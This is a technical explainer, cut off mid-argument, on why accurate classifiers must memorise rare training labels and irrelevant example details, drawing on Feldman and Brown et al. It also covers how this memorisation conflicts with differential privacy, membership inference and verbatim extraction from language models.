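# Why some learning tasks force models to memorise training data, and how that conflicts with differential privacy

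## What do memorisation and differential privacy mean?

Machine learning builds a predictive model from a set of examples called the training sample. A model has memorised part of its sample when it carries information about particular examples beyond the patterns the examples share. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one example can influence the trained model. Whether this guarantee is compatible with high accuracy depends on why models memorise. Memorisation may be an artefact of current training methods that better engineering would remove, or some learning tasks may require it of every accurate model. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked which is true for the labels of training examples. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended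 the question to the examples themselves, including details irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a classifier names the species in a photograph of a bird, and its training sample of n photographs contains hundreds of house sparrows and a single shoebill. The training error is the share of those n photographs that the classifier mislabels, and the test error is the share it mislabels among new photographs from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Textbooks treat a wide gap as a symptom of overfitting, which means that the model has fitted accidents of its sample, such as a mislabelled picture, and so captures the pattern less well. Their remedy is regularisation, a penalty on complexity that outweighs the benefit of fitting isolated oddities.

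Current practice differs greatly from that account. Feldman observes that deep networks typically label 95 to 100 per cent of their training data correctly, even where their test accuracy is often only 50 to 80 per cent, so they must be fitting outliers and mistakes too. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, review cases of "benign overfitting", in which a very large model fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well on new data. A wide gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not show whether the fitting did harm or good, and finding out requires a measure that applies to individual examples.

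### Memorising a label

Feldman's measure of label memorisation compares two training runs. Write A for the learning algorithm, S for the sample, x_i and y_i for the i-th example and its recorded label, and h for the model that A produces. Then

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, training on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, training on S without example i].

The probabilities are taken over A's random choices, such as the order in which it processes the data. A label counts as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. This means the model gets the label right but would probably have got it wrong without that example.

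The calculation is easiest for the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores every training photograph and gives a new picture the label of the most similar stored one. After training on the full sample, the rule matches the shoebill photograph to itself and outputs "shoebill" with probability 1. If we delete that photograph and retrain, the closest stored picture is, say, a grey heron, so the probability of "shoebill" is 0. Hence mem = 1 − 0 = 1. For an ordinary sparrow, both probabilities are 1 because the closest remaining picture is another sparrow, so mem = 0.

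The score does not depend on whether the recorded label is true. If someone labelled one of the sparrows as a heron, the nearest-neighbour rule would score 1 on that picture too, since nothing else in the sample supports that label for it. The score does depend on how specific the labels are. If the only labels were "bird" and "mammal", the rule would still label the shoebill correctly after its removal from the sample, because the nearest picture would be the heron, and the shoebill's score would fall to 0.

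Averaged over random samples, label memorisation equals the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. The average of the first probability is the training accuracy. The second probability concerns an example absent from training, so its average is the test accuracy after training on n − 1 examples, which is nearly the same as after training on n. Feldman cites an experiment on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which the experimenters replaced every label with a random one. A standard network still reached a training error of 9 per cent, with a test error of 99.9 per cent, which puts average memorisation at about 0.91. Because the labels were random, the network could fit them only by memorising them individually. With natural labels the gap is smaller but often above 20 percentage points, and Feldman's main theorem explains why an accurate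 classifier cannot close it when there are many rare species.

### Memorising a whole example

The shoebill photograph contains far more than the word "shoebill". Information theory offers a way to count the rest. The entropy H(S) of a random sample S is, roughly, the average number of bits in its shortest description. The mutual information between the sample and a model M is the average number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about S:

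I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M),

where H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who holds M. If S is one fair coin flip and M an exact copy of it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If M reports the flip correctly only three times in four, the figure is 0.19 bits.

On its own this is a poor measure of memorisation, since a model that shared no information with its sample would have learned nothing from it. Brown and colleagues therefore condition on P, the distribution that generates the examples. Their quantity is

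I(M; S | P) = H(S | P) − H(S | M, P).

Imagine an observer who knows all about P, including what shoebills look like and how common they are, but has not seen the sample. H(S | P) is that observer's uncertainty about which photographs the developers happened to collect, and H(S | M, P) is what remains after the observer has inspected the model. Whatever the model contains about shoebills in general is old news to the observer and counts for nothing. What counts is information about this photograph, such as the angle of the light or the reeds in the background. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, call the quantity excess data memorisation and give an equivalent form:

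I(M; S | P) = I(M; S) − I(M; P).

The excess is the total information about the sample S minus the part that concerns the distribution P, because the learner has access to P only through S.

Suppose that a photograph consists of d = 1,000 black or white pixels. The species fixes 100 of them, in known positions but with values that the learner cannot guess beforehand, and the other 900 are coin flips. A nearest-neighbour model that stores the one shoebill photograph has 1,000 bits of mutual information with it. Of these, 100 concern the species, so the excess is 900. A model that stores only the 100 species pixels has an excess of zero and recognises shoebills at least as well. Storing only those pixels becomes difficult when one photograph is not enough to identify them, as in the tasks from which Brown and colleagues derive their lower bounds. P must also be unknown, because a learner given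 P could write down the best classifier without using the sample, and would memorise nothing.

A model can have high label memorisation and low excess data memorisation, or the reverse. Suppose the classifier stores a 64-bit fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture, instead of the photograph itself, and returns "shoebill" whenever an input's fingerprint matches. Label memorisation is still 1, but the model holds at most 64 bits about the picture and can't use the fingerprint to recognise any other shoebill. If a model file instead contains the whole photograph in a section that plays no part in its predictions, label memorisation is 0 and the excess is the full 900 bits. The excess is a property of the released file, so re-encoding a model can change it. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) reviews results on whether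 models must memorise and concludes that memorisation may be unavoidable for some outputs and classes of learner, but avoidable after a suitable randomised compression of the model.

### Verbatim extraction

Most public discussion of memorisation involves an attacker who prompts a language model and gets back a passage of its training text word for word. The definitions above don't require an attacker. Measuring verbatim extraction requires a protocol. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely under differential privacy, describes one. The developers gave models the first 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) of a training passage and compared the output with the next 50. They counted the passage as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the two texts were within an edit distance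 of 10 per cent.

Feldman and colleagues object to defining memorisation by extraction because a different prompt length, a better attack or a small change in training would give a different count of extracted examples. They add that extraction does not separate facts a model ought to retain, such as the capitals of countries, from irrelevant private details. They still treat it as evidence of a real problem, citing an estimate that an attacker could recover at least 0.852 per cent of the training data behind the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

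Neither extraction nor memorisation bounds the other. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) constructed one training procedure that memorises a record no attacker can retrieve, and another whose output yields a record in full without changing the usual scores, which depend only on the model's predictions along that record. A failed extraction is thus weak evidence that a model did not memorise. Conversely, Brown and colleagues state that their mutual information bounds do not establish whether an attacker with realistic computing power could recover anything.

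### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, constrains the training procedure and makes no assumption about the attack. Call two samples S and S′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

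Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^epsilon · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + delta.

S and S′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. The nearest-neighbour rule violates this bound. Let E be the set of models that contain the shoebill photograph. E has probability 1 if the photograph is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The inequality then becomes 1 ≤ 0 + delta, which no useful delta satisfies, however large epsilon is.

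A private algorithm needs randomness to make its outputs on neighbouring datasets hard to tell apart. The standard small example is randomised response, a survey technique in which each respondent gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. Changing a respondent's true answer changes the probability of a "yes" by a factor of 3, so epsilon is ln 3, about 1.1, and delta is zero. This is the unreliable coin report from above, which carries 0.19 bits. For neural networks, the randomness usually comes from a method called DP-SGD, which adds noise in every training step.

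Epsilon limits how reliably an attacker who inspects the released model can tell whether the shoebill photograph was in the sample. Researchers call this attack tracing, or membership inference. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that the definition amounts to a limit on every test the attacker could use: the test must either raise many false alarms or miss many records that were present. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses the limit as a probability. An attacker who starts at even odds that the record was present can raise that probability to at most 1/(1 + e^−epsilon).

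Differential privacy also caps label memorisation. Che and colleagues proved that the score cannot exceed (e^epsilon − 1)/(e^epsilon + 1) when delta is zero. They compute the score by replacing the example with a random one instead of deleting it, as Feldman does. Randomised response reaches this cap exactly, with a score of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The table gives the limits for three values of epsilon, again with delta at zero.

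| Upper limit | epsilon = 1 | epsilon = 2 | epsilon = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between the two probabilities | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| Attacker's final belief in membership, starting from 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.97% |
| Attacker's final belief in membership, starting from 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 75% |
| Share of members detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | 2.7% | 7.4% | 99.97% |
| Label memorisation | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.999 |

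At epsilon = 1, the shoebill's label cannot reach the memorisation threshold of 0.5. At epsilon = 8, the inequality allows almost complete memorisation and lets an attacker be almost certain. These are upper limits, and a given model may leak far less. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that any epsilon above zero gives up perfect protection, so developers must test experimentally what a release discloses. It also notes applications with epsilon above 50. Its argument seems too severe for epsilon = 1, since the limits in the table apply to every attack, but it is fair from epsilon = 8 upwards. Any protection there comes from the particular algorithm and data, and one failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail. Among deployed systems, the next-word models in Google's Gboard keyboard have epsilons from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language,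 according to the blog *Ted is writing things*.

Delta is the amount of probability that escapes the multiplicative bound. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability delta, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0. On n records it exposes n × delta of them on average, so a delta of 1/n permits the exposure of about one person per run, and designers generally want a much smaller value. The guarantee in *VaultGemma* has epsilon = 2 and delta = 1.1 × 10^−10. Its 13 trillion training tokens, in sequences of 1,024, would make nearly 13 billion records, so this delta is slightly larger than 1/n, which is about 0.8 × 10^−10. The two parameters alone would not rule out publishing records wholesale, but the protection from its training noise weakens gradually and does not fail in that way.

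The definition of differential privacy implies immunity to post-processing: whatever anyone does with the released model, without going back to the training data, keeps the same epsilon and delta. This is because any event concerning the result of further processing is also an event concerning the model, and the definition already covers all such events. The guarantee therefore still holds if someone prompts the model, fine-tunes it on other data, or attacks it with a method nobody has yet devised.

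The other is group privacy, which describes how the guarantee decays for several records at once. Let S and S″ differ in two records, with S′ as the intermediate step. Applying the definition twice gives

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^epsilon · (e^epsilon · Pr[A(S″) ∈ E] + delta) + delta,

so the parameters for the pair are 2 × epsilon and (e^epsilon + 1) × delta. For l records the same argument yields l × epsilon and at most l e^((l−1)epsilon) delta. At epsilon = 1, a group of ten photographs has an epsilon of 10 and a delta some 81,000 times the original. For the hundreds of sparrows the bound has no force at all, which is why a private classifier can learn to recognise sparrows: no single photograph is indispensable. The guarantee applies at full strength to the lone shoebill, whose photograph is also the only evidence of its species.

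Like conditioning on P, differential privacy does not treat general knowledge as a leak about individuals. A study linking smoking to cancer changes what an insurer infers about every smoker, including those who never took part, without breaching the guarantee.

### What counts as one record

An epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a "record". In *VaultGemma*, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or a fragment of a long one. Repeated sequences count as separate records, and the sampling procedure could include a document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. If seven copies of a short document landed in seven different sequences, the document's guarantee under group privacy would have an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 0.00013.

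Other developers count everything one person contributes in a set period as one record. According to the blog Ted is writing things, a Google product that publishes travel statistics has an epsilon of 2 for each user and week, so the bound for one person's travel over 52 weeks is 104. Likewise, if one naturalist contributed the bird classifier's shoebill photograph and forty of its heron photographs, training with epsilon = 1 per photograph guarantees that naturalist only an epsilon of 41.

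## Why must an accurate classifier memorise the labels of rare examples?

Memorising the label of the lone shoebill improves a classifier only if other shoebills turn up later. A single shoebill in a sample of 50,000 photographs is typical if one photograph in 50,000 from the source shows that species. But the rate could also be one in 50 million, because if the source has enough extremely rare kinds, some of them will appear in every sample. The label is worth learning at the higher rate, since there may be thousands of kinds about as common, but it is practically worthless at the lower one. A learner can't tell from the sample which rate is correct, so it can be sure of learning the valuable labels only by memorising the worthless ones too. Feldman turned this argument into a theorem that quantifies how much error each label a learner fails to fit adds.

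### Feldman's model

In the model, the data is a mixture of N subpopulations, which are groups of similar data points that share a label, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. In the basic version, each subpopulation is a single point, so all its photographs are identical. For each learning problem, every subpopulation gets a frequency picked at random from a list called the prior, and the frequencies are then rescaled to sum to 1. A labelling rule, chosen at random and independently of the frequencies, gives each subpopulation its label. The learner gets n labelled examples. It may also be given the prior, which shows roughly how many subpopulations have each frequency but not which ones are common.

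Feldman scores a learner by its expected error over all the problems that can arise in this way. The learner's excess error is its expected error minus that of the best learner given the same number of examples.

The interesting priors are long-tailed, meaning that many rare subpopulations together make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman cites SUN, a collection of annotated scenes, as evidence that real data look like this. A few object classes in SUN have very many examples, and most have few. Within a class such as buses or people, a few partial views are likewise common and most are rare.

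### What an unfitted label costs

A subpopulation of frequency q adds q to the error of any model that mislabels it. The learner does not have q, so the relevant quantity is its average over all the problems that could have produced the sample. For a subpopulation that occurs l times in the sample, call this average tau_l. A subpopulation of frequency q fills l given places in the sample and no others with probability q^l (1 − q)^(n−l). Bayes' rule weights each possible q by that probability:

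tau_l = E[q · q^l (1 − q)^(n−l)] / E[q^l (1 − q)^(n−l)],

where the averages run over the rescaled frequencies. The rest of the sample drops out of the formula. Once we set aside the share q, the other frequencies are a fresh draw from the same process, whatever q was. In particular, tau_1 is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once, or equivalently the probability that the next test photograph comes from it. An example that is the only one from its subpopulation is called a singleton.

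Now write f for the true labelling and h for the trained model. Given the sample, the expected error is the sum, over all N subpopulations x, of

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] × (expected frequency of x).

Multiplying the two factors is legitimate because frequencies and labels are independent: finding out that the model mislabels x reveals nothing about how common x is. For a point in the sample, f(x) is the recorded label, so each mislabelled point seen l times contributes tau_l. For a point outside the sample, no learner can do better than choose the most probable label given the data. The best learner therefore fits every label it has seen and picks the most probable label everywhere else. Any other learner has

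expected error ≥ optimum + sum over l of tau_l × (expected number of distinct points seen l times that the model mislabels).

This is Feldman's Theorem 2.3. It holds for every sample as well as on average. The best learner does not need to know the prior. Feldman and colleagues later used tau_l to bound how much information a model must hold about subpopulations seen l times.

### The Zipf case

In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If N = n = 50,000, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the most common subpopulation makes up 8.8 per cent of the data and the rarest has a frequency of about 0.09/n. Feldman calculates that singletons make up about 17 per cent of the sample, or about 8,500 photographs, and that tau_1 is about 0.47/n.

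Together, the subpopulations those singletons come from make up 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 per cent, of future data. If there are ten equally common classes and a learner labels the singletons at random, it gets nine in ten of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 percentage points.

Even the best possible learner errs on about 15 per cent of test photographs. Some 37,000 of the 50,000 subpopulations never appear in the sample, and together they hold 17 per cent of the data. The learner can only guess their labels and is wrong 90 per cent of the time, which gives an error of 0.9 × 17 = 15.3 per cent. Singletons also make up 17 per cent of the sample, and the Good–Turing estimator explains the match. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) describes this classical statistical method, which uses the proportion of singletons in a sample to estimate the probability of everything unseen.

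The same method can estimate tau_1 from data, without a prior. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, which applies Good–Turing to sentence parsing, gives the estimated frequency of an item seen once as 2N_2/(nN_1), where N_1 and N_2 are the numbers of items seen once and twice. The Zipf sample should contain about 8,520 subpopulations seen once and 2,010 seen twice, which gives 0.47/n again.

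About 57 per cent of these singletons come from subpopulations rarer than 1/(3n), and memorising them brings only 22 per cent of the total benefit. A learner that could identify them would lose little by ignoring them.

### When the cost vanishes

Memorisation is worthwhile only when a good deal of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, however many singletons there are. Feldman's Lemma 2.6 shows that tau_1 is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. In the Zipf case that share is about 16 per cent, so the lower bound is only 0.03/n, a fifteenth of the true value. The bound has the right order of magnitude in n but is too loose for estimating the error added by not memorising.

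Lemma 2.7 covers the opposite situation, in which every subpopulation is either far rarer than 1/n or far more common. A common subpopulation hardly ever appears just once: if we expect 25 examples of it, the probability of seeing exactly one is about 3 in 10 billion. A singleton is then almost certainly an outlier. Precisely, let theta be at most 1/(2n), and let beta be the share of the data in subpopulations no more frequent than theta. If no frequency lies between theta and t/n, where t = ln(1/(theta × beta)) + 2, then tau_1 is at most 2 × theta. With theta = 1/(2n²), a learner that ignores every singleton loses at most 1/n. (One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the lemma is correct.)

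The table compares four priors for n = 50,000 and ten classes, assuming the listed frequencies are exact. Brown and colleagues use the uniform prior as their simplest example, and the mixture of 1/n and 1/n² comes from Feldman.

| Frequencies of the subpopulations | Singletons in the sample | tau_1 | Best possible error | Added error if singletons get random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1/n | 37% | 1/n | 33% | 33 points |
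| Zipf, N = n | 17% | 0.47/n | 15% | 7 points |
| Half the data at 1/n, half at 1/n² | 68% | 0.27/n | 62% | 17 points |
| Half the data at 1/100, half at 1/n² | 50% | 0.00002/n | 45% | 0.001 points |

If each subpopulation in the common half of the data has frequency 1/100 instead of 1/n, leaving singletons unfitted adds almost no error, although they still make up half the sample. At 1/n, 27 per cent of the singletons are worth learning, and a learner given the true frequencies could leave the others unfitted and add at most 1/n to its error. Brown and colleagues give a more extreme example with 2^n subpopulations, in which ignoring the rare half would add only an exponentially small error if the learner could identify it.

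Standard methods for controlling overfitting lead to the wrong choice of model here. A developer using them typically picks the model with the lowest upper bound on test error, computed from the sample. Such a bound must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, in which case fitting singletons brings no benefit. Feldman shows that minimising either of two common bounds of this type, based on Rademacher complexity and on leave-one-out stability, would produce a model that fits none of the singletons. Bounds that make no assumption about the distribution don't help either, because they must hold for the uniform distribution over all N points, on which every learner does about equally badly when N is much larger than n.

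### Wrong labels

Real samples contain labelling mistakes, and Theorem 2.4 extends the result to them. For singleton number i, let conf_i be the probability that the recorded label is right, given the whole sample, minus the probability of its strongest rival, or zero if the difference is negative:

conf_i = max{0, Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] − max over y ≠ y_i of Pr[f(x_i) = y]}.

Then

excess error ≥ tau_1 × expected sum over singletons of conf_i × Pr[h(x_i) ≠ y_i].

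Equation 5 of Feldman's preprint has min where the outer max should be. This must be a misprint, because with min the margin could never be positive and the theorem would be vacuous.

Suppose careless annotators replaced a fifth of all labels with random ones from the ten classes. A singleton's label is then right with probability 0.82, and each of the other nine labels is right with probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.8. In the Zipf case, guessing the singletons' labels at random still adds 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.8 percentage points of error. The best strategy is to fit all the singletons, including the 18 per cent with wrong labels. By contrast, hundreds of correctly labelled sparrows outweigh one mislabelled as a heron, and fitting that mistake can do harm.

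Li and colleagues object that theories of this kind fail to separate atypical examples, which a model should learn, from mislabelled ones, which someone should correct. The objection does not apply to the theorem, which concerns a learner that cannot tell the two apart, but it is sound as practical advice. If a second annotator checks the singletons, the learner has more information than the theorem assumes and no longer needs to memorise the mistakes.

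### From identical points to photographs

In the basic model, a classifier that mislabels a training point also mislabels every future copy of it. But real photographs never recur exactly, so a developer could patch any classifier to give wrong answers on its exact training photographs without changing its test error. Fitting the training labels can therefore affect accuracy only if the algorithm treats training photographs and similar new ones in much the same way.

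Feldman calls this property subpopulation coupling. An algorithm is coupled with strength lambda_l if, for subpopulations with l examples in the sample, the probability of any prediction outcome differs by at most 1 − lambda_l between a training photograph and a new photograph from the same subpopulation. If the model is certain to mislabel the training photograph, it mislabels the new one with probability at least lambda_l. Theorem 2.3 then holds with each tau_l multiplied by lambda_l.

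Theorem 3.2, the printed version of this result, is slightly too strong because it applies the same factor to randomised predictions. If the model mislabels the training photograph with probability p, the definition guarantees only that it mislabels new ones with probability at least p − (1 − lambda_l), which is less than lambda_l × p. The difference shrinks to zero as lambda_l approaches 1, and in both of Feldman's examples lambda_1 is 1 or close to it.

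Coupling is perfect for the nearest-neighbour rule if any two photographs from one subpopulation are closer to each other than to anything outside it. The label of one stored shoebill then determines the prediction for all shoebills.

Large-margin linear classifiers are the harder case. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a photograph's d features and uses the sign of the sum to choose a label. A large margin means that the training points lie well away from the boundary. Suppose that photographs from the same subpopulation point in similar directions in feature space, while those from different subpopulations are almost perpendicular. The classifier's weight vector is a combination of the training photographs' feature vectors. Photographs of herons and sparrows contribute almost nothing to the score of the shoebill photograph, because they are nearly perpendicular to it. The classifier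 can therefore achieve its margin on the shoebill photograph only by giving that photograph a substantial coefficient in the combination. A new shoebill photograph points in a similar direction, so the same term determines its label.

In Feldman's illustration, where subpopulations are scattered around random centres, a dimension d of order n², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to meet this geometric requirement. At n = 50,000 that is about 2.5 billion, far more than the few thousand features that an image classifier typically computes in its last layer, though a much smaller d may also suffice. Feldman does not prove that deep networks are coupled, but observes that they behave in some respects like nearest-neighbour and linear rules. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later ran experiments to test whether deep networks are coupled in practice.

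### From fitting to memorising

Fitting a label requires memorisation only if the rest of the sample does not give the label away. Rearranged, the definition of label memorisation reads:

Pr[h(x_i) ≠ y_i, training on S] = Pr[h(x_i) ≠ y_i, training on S without example i] − mem(A, S, i).

If all ten labels remain equally likely given the other examples, the first term on the right averages 0.9 for singletons, and only memorisation can reduce the error. In the Zipf case, a learner within one point of the optimum can mislabel at most 12 per cent of its singletons, so its average memorisation score on them must be at least 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78. A learner whose scores never exceed 0.5 loses at least 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. Differential privacy imposes a limit of this sort, so the theorem also gives a minimum loss of accuracy for private learners, which varies between subgroups.

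Memorisation is still necessary if the labels are not random but follow a simple rule, provided no efficient algorithm can find that rule. If the learner can find the rule, as when the only labels are "bird" and "mammal", it should still fit the singletons but does not need to memorise them.

Feldman's Lemma 4.2 equates average label memorisation with the generalisation gap, though the preprint has the sign wrong. In the Zipf case, the best learner has a training error of zero and a test error of 15.3 per cent, so the gap is 0.153. Its memorisation score averages 0.9 on the singletons, which are 17 per cent of the sample. The score is zero on every other example, because when one copy is removed, another remains to supply the label. The average over the whole sample is therefore also 0.153.

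A learner that fits every point seen at least twice but gives random labels to points seen only once has a training error of 15 per cent and a test error of nearly 23 per cent, a gap of only about 7 points. A developer who preferred the smaller gap would choose the worse classifier. This learner still memorises, but now it memorises the labels of points seen exactly twice, because removing one copy leaves a point seen only once, which it labels at random.

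### How far the assumptions carry

The proof assumes that the frequencies of subpopulations are independent of each other and of the labels, so the count l is the only clue to how common a subpopulation is. Real data usually contain other clues. A blurred picture of half a wing is more likely to be an accident than a new species, and a developer with a field guide has some idea of how common shoebills are. The expected frequency would then vary from one singleton to the next, and a learner could avoid memorising the least promising ones with little loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues also assume independent subpopulations, and call this a significant simplification for language and images. They believe that weaker results would hold without this assumption, as long as the learner cannot tell useful information from useless, but they do not prove it.

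The theorem also concerns averages over the prior. For any single distribution, a learner tailored to it can ignore the outliers and do just as well, but Feldman rules out a learner that does this across all the problems the prior can generate.

Feldman compares a learner with the best possible learner at the same sample size n, whereas learning theory more often uses the best rule in some class, or a perfect predictor, as its standard. Suppose there are two classes, and half the data consists of examples with frequency 1/n and half of examples with frequency 1/n². Even the best learner then errs on 34 per cent of new examples, and a learner that guesses on singletons loses another 9 points. Comparing that learner with a perfect predictor would obscure the 9 points behind the larger, unavoidable error, while Feldman's comparison isolates them. However, the result applies only at a fixed sample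 size, and does not exclude reaching the same accuracy with less memorisation from a larger sample.

### Harmless and necessary memorisation

The theory of benign overfitting supports a weaker claim, that interpolation (fitting every training label) need not hurt accuracy. In settings that include linear regression, theorists have proved that interpolation can come close to the lowest possible error even when some labels are wrong. But Feldman points out that for the same problems, some methods that do not interpolate do as well or better. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the most accurate classifiers so often interpolate. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) make the same point in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, where adding regularisation can improve test accuracy further, though the model then no longer fits every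 label.

Memorisation is necessary in their own model for a different reason. A fixed rule generates most of the training labels, and the rest, which they call facts, are random. New inputs always follow the rule, so the facts are noise for prediction. Memorisation is necessary only because the evaluation also tests whether the learner can recall the facts. Many of the kernel methods they analyse can reach the best accuracy on the rule if tuned for it, but far fewer can do so while recalling every fact. Feldman's model has no separate recall test, and memorised labels help classify new examples from the same subpopulations.

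Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, looked for the same effect in continuous data. They placed the positive examples in one cluster, most of the negatives in a cluster on one side of it, and the remaining negatives in a cluster on the other side. A standard linear classifier cannot separate the positives from both negative clusters. If the minority cluster makes up a tenth of the negatives, the linear classifier's error stays near 5 per cent however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that models the minority cluster separately can bring the error close to zero. The result supports the view that rare groups matter, but it concerns the classifier's capacity more than the memorisation of labels. The minority cluster has a fixed share of the data, so a large sample contains many examples of it, and removing any one of them changes almost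 nothing.

Language models also need memory to store facts that follow no rule. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a large set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset is true, and a model that sees every true claim in training. If the model's confidence scores carry at most R nats of information per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then a model that accepts all the true claims must also accept at least a fraction e^−R of the false ones. Keeping false acceptances to 1 per cent therefore requires at least 6.6 bits per fact, whatever the confidence threshold. These bits would not count as excess data memorisation, because they describe the world rather than accidents of the sample.

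Memorisation can also help without any prior on frequencies. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that must come close to the best rule in a given class under every distribution. Each input has one fixed label, but the true labelling may lie outside the class. Let K be the largest number of inputs on which two rules in the class disagree. An earlier algorithm that only memorised needed a sample that grows in proportion to K. Ben-David and colleagues combine memorisation with choosing the rule that best fits the sample, which reduces the growth to the cube root of K, and they prove that for some classes no algorithm can do substantially better. Memorising is therefore one way to reach nearly the smallest possible sample size, but unlike Feldman, they do not prove that a learner must memorise to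 reach it.

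## When must a model store whole examples, irrelevant details included?

In Feldman's basic model, all photographs of the shoebill are identical, so a short fingerprint of one is enough to recognise the rest. Real photographs differ, so the classifier has to determine whether a new picture is similar enough to the one it trained on, even though it has no information about which similarities matter. Brown and colleagues proved that on some tasks of this kind, every model with close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of the bits in its training sample, although most of those bits are irrelevant to the task.

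For n examples of d bits each, their theorem is

I(M; S | P) ≥ c × n × d,

where the left-hand side is the excess data memorisation and c is a constant that depends only on how near the learner comes to the optimum. It holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. As in Feldman's model, the learner knows the process that generates P but not P itself, and it competes with the best learner given the same n examples. The information is an average over possible distributions, so for every near-optimal learner there is at least one distribution on which it memorises this much. Earlier lower bounds of this kind grew at most with the logarithm of d, which is about 10 when d is 1,000.

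Brown, in *What must machine learning models memorize?*, compares the irrelevant bits to a passage from a Harry Potter book that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had memorised, since many people speak English without having read the book. He also points out that a model must be large to hold so much information, so shrinking it substantially on such tasks makes it less accurate. Training may need even more memory than the finished model. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, studied algorithms that read each example once and use close to the minimum number of examples. For one family of classifiers that take about d log d bits to write down, they proved that such an algorithm needs on the order of d² bits of working memory, ignoring logarithmic factors.

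### A game with one message

The proof concentrates on singletons, which are training examples whose subpopulation appears only once in the sample. In the simplest setting, n examples are drawn from N = n subpopulations, all with frequency 1/n. The probability that a given example is a singleton is then (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for large n. A sample of 500 therefore contains about 184 singletons on average. When the frequencies are unequal, the result also depends on tau_1, the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation.

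Brown and colleagues relate learning from singletons to a two-player game. Alice receives one labelled example from each of k subpopulations. Bob receives a new, unlabelled point from one of the k, chosen at random, and has to predict its label. Alice can send Bob one message, which she must write without seeing his point. Her message represents the model, and Bob's point is the test example. If Bob needs a message containing many bits about Alice's examples to predict well, then any accurate model must contain those bits too.

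Any learning algorithm gives Alice a strategy. She treats her k examples as the singletons of a larger sample and invents the other n − k examples from made-up subpopulations. She can do this because the subpopulations are independent and she knows how they are generated. She then trains on the combined sample and sends Bob the resulting model. The combined sample has the same distribution as a real one with k singletons, so Bob's error equals the algorithm's error on test points from singleton subpopulations. If all subpopulations are equally frequent, those points make up 37 per cent of all test points. If the algorithm has excess error alpha on the whole task and cannot beat the best learner on the other test points, its excess error in the game is at most alpha/0.37, or about 2.7 × alpha. Brown and colleagues check for each task that any gain on those other points is negligible.

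The remaining step separates excess memorisation from legitimate learning. Write S_1 for the singletons. Then

I(M; S_1 | P) ≥ I(M; S_1) − I(S_1; P).

The last term is the information that the singletons carry about the distribution. To prove that a model must memorise irrelevant details, it is enough to show that the message must contain much more information about the examples than the examples contain about the distribution.

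### Predicting the next symbol

The first task is a simplified form of text prediction. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of d random bits. An example consists of the subpopulation's number and the first l bits of its string, where l is a random length from 0 to d − 1. The label is the next bit. In the full task, noise flips each bit of the prefix and the label with probability r. The argument is easiest to follow for a single subpopulation without noise.

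Alice then holds a prefix and its label, while Bob holds another prefix of the same string and needs the bit that follows it. Slightly more than half the time, Alice's example is long enough to include that bit. Otherwise Bob can only guess, so the best possible error is about 1/4. If Alice knew the length of Bob's prefix, she could send the one bit he needs. Since she doesn't, her message has to let him predict the bit at any position in her string.

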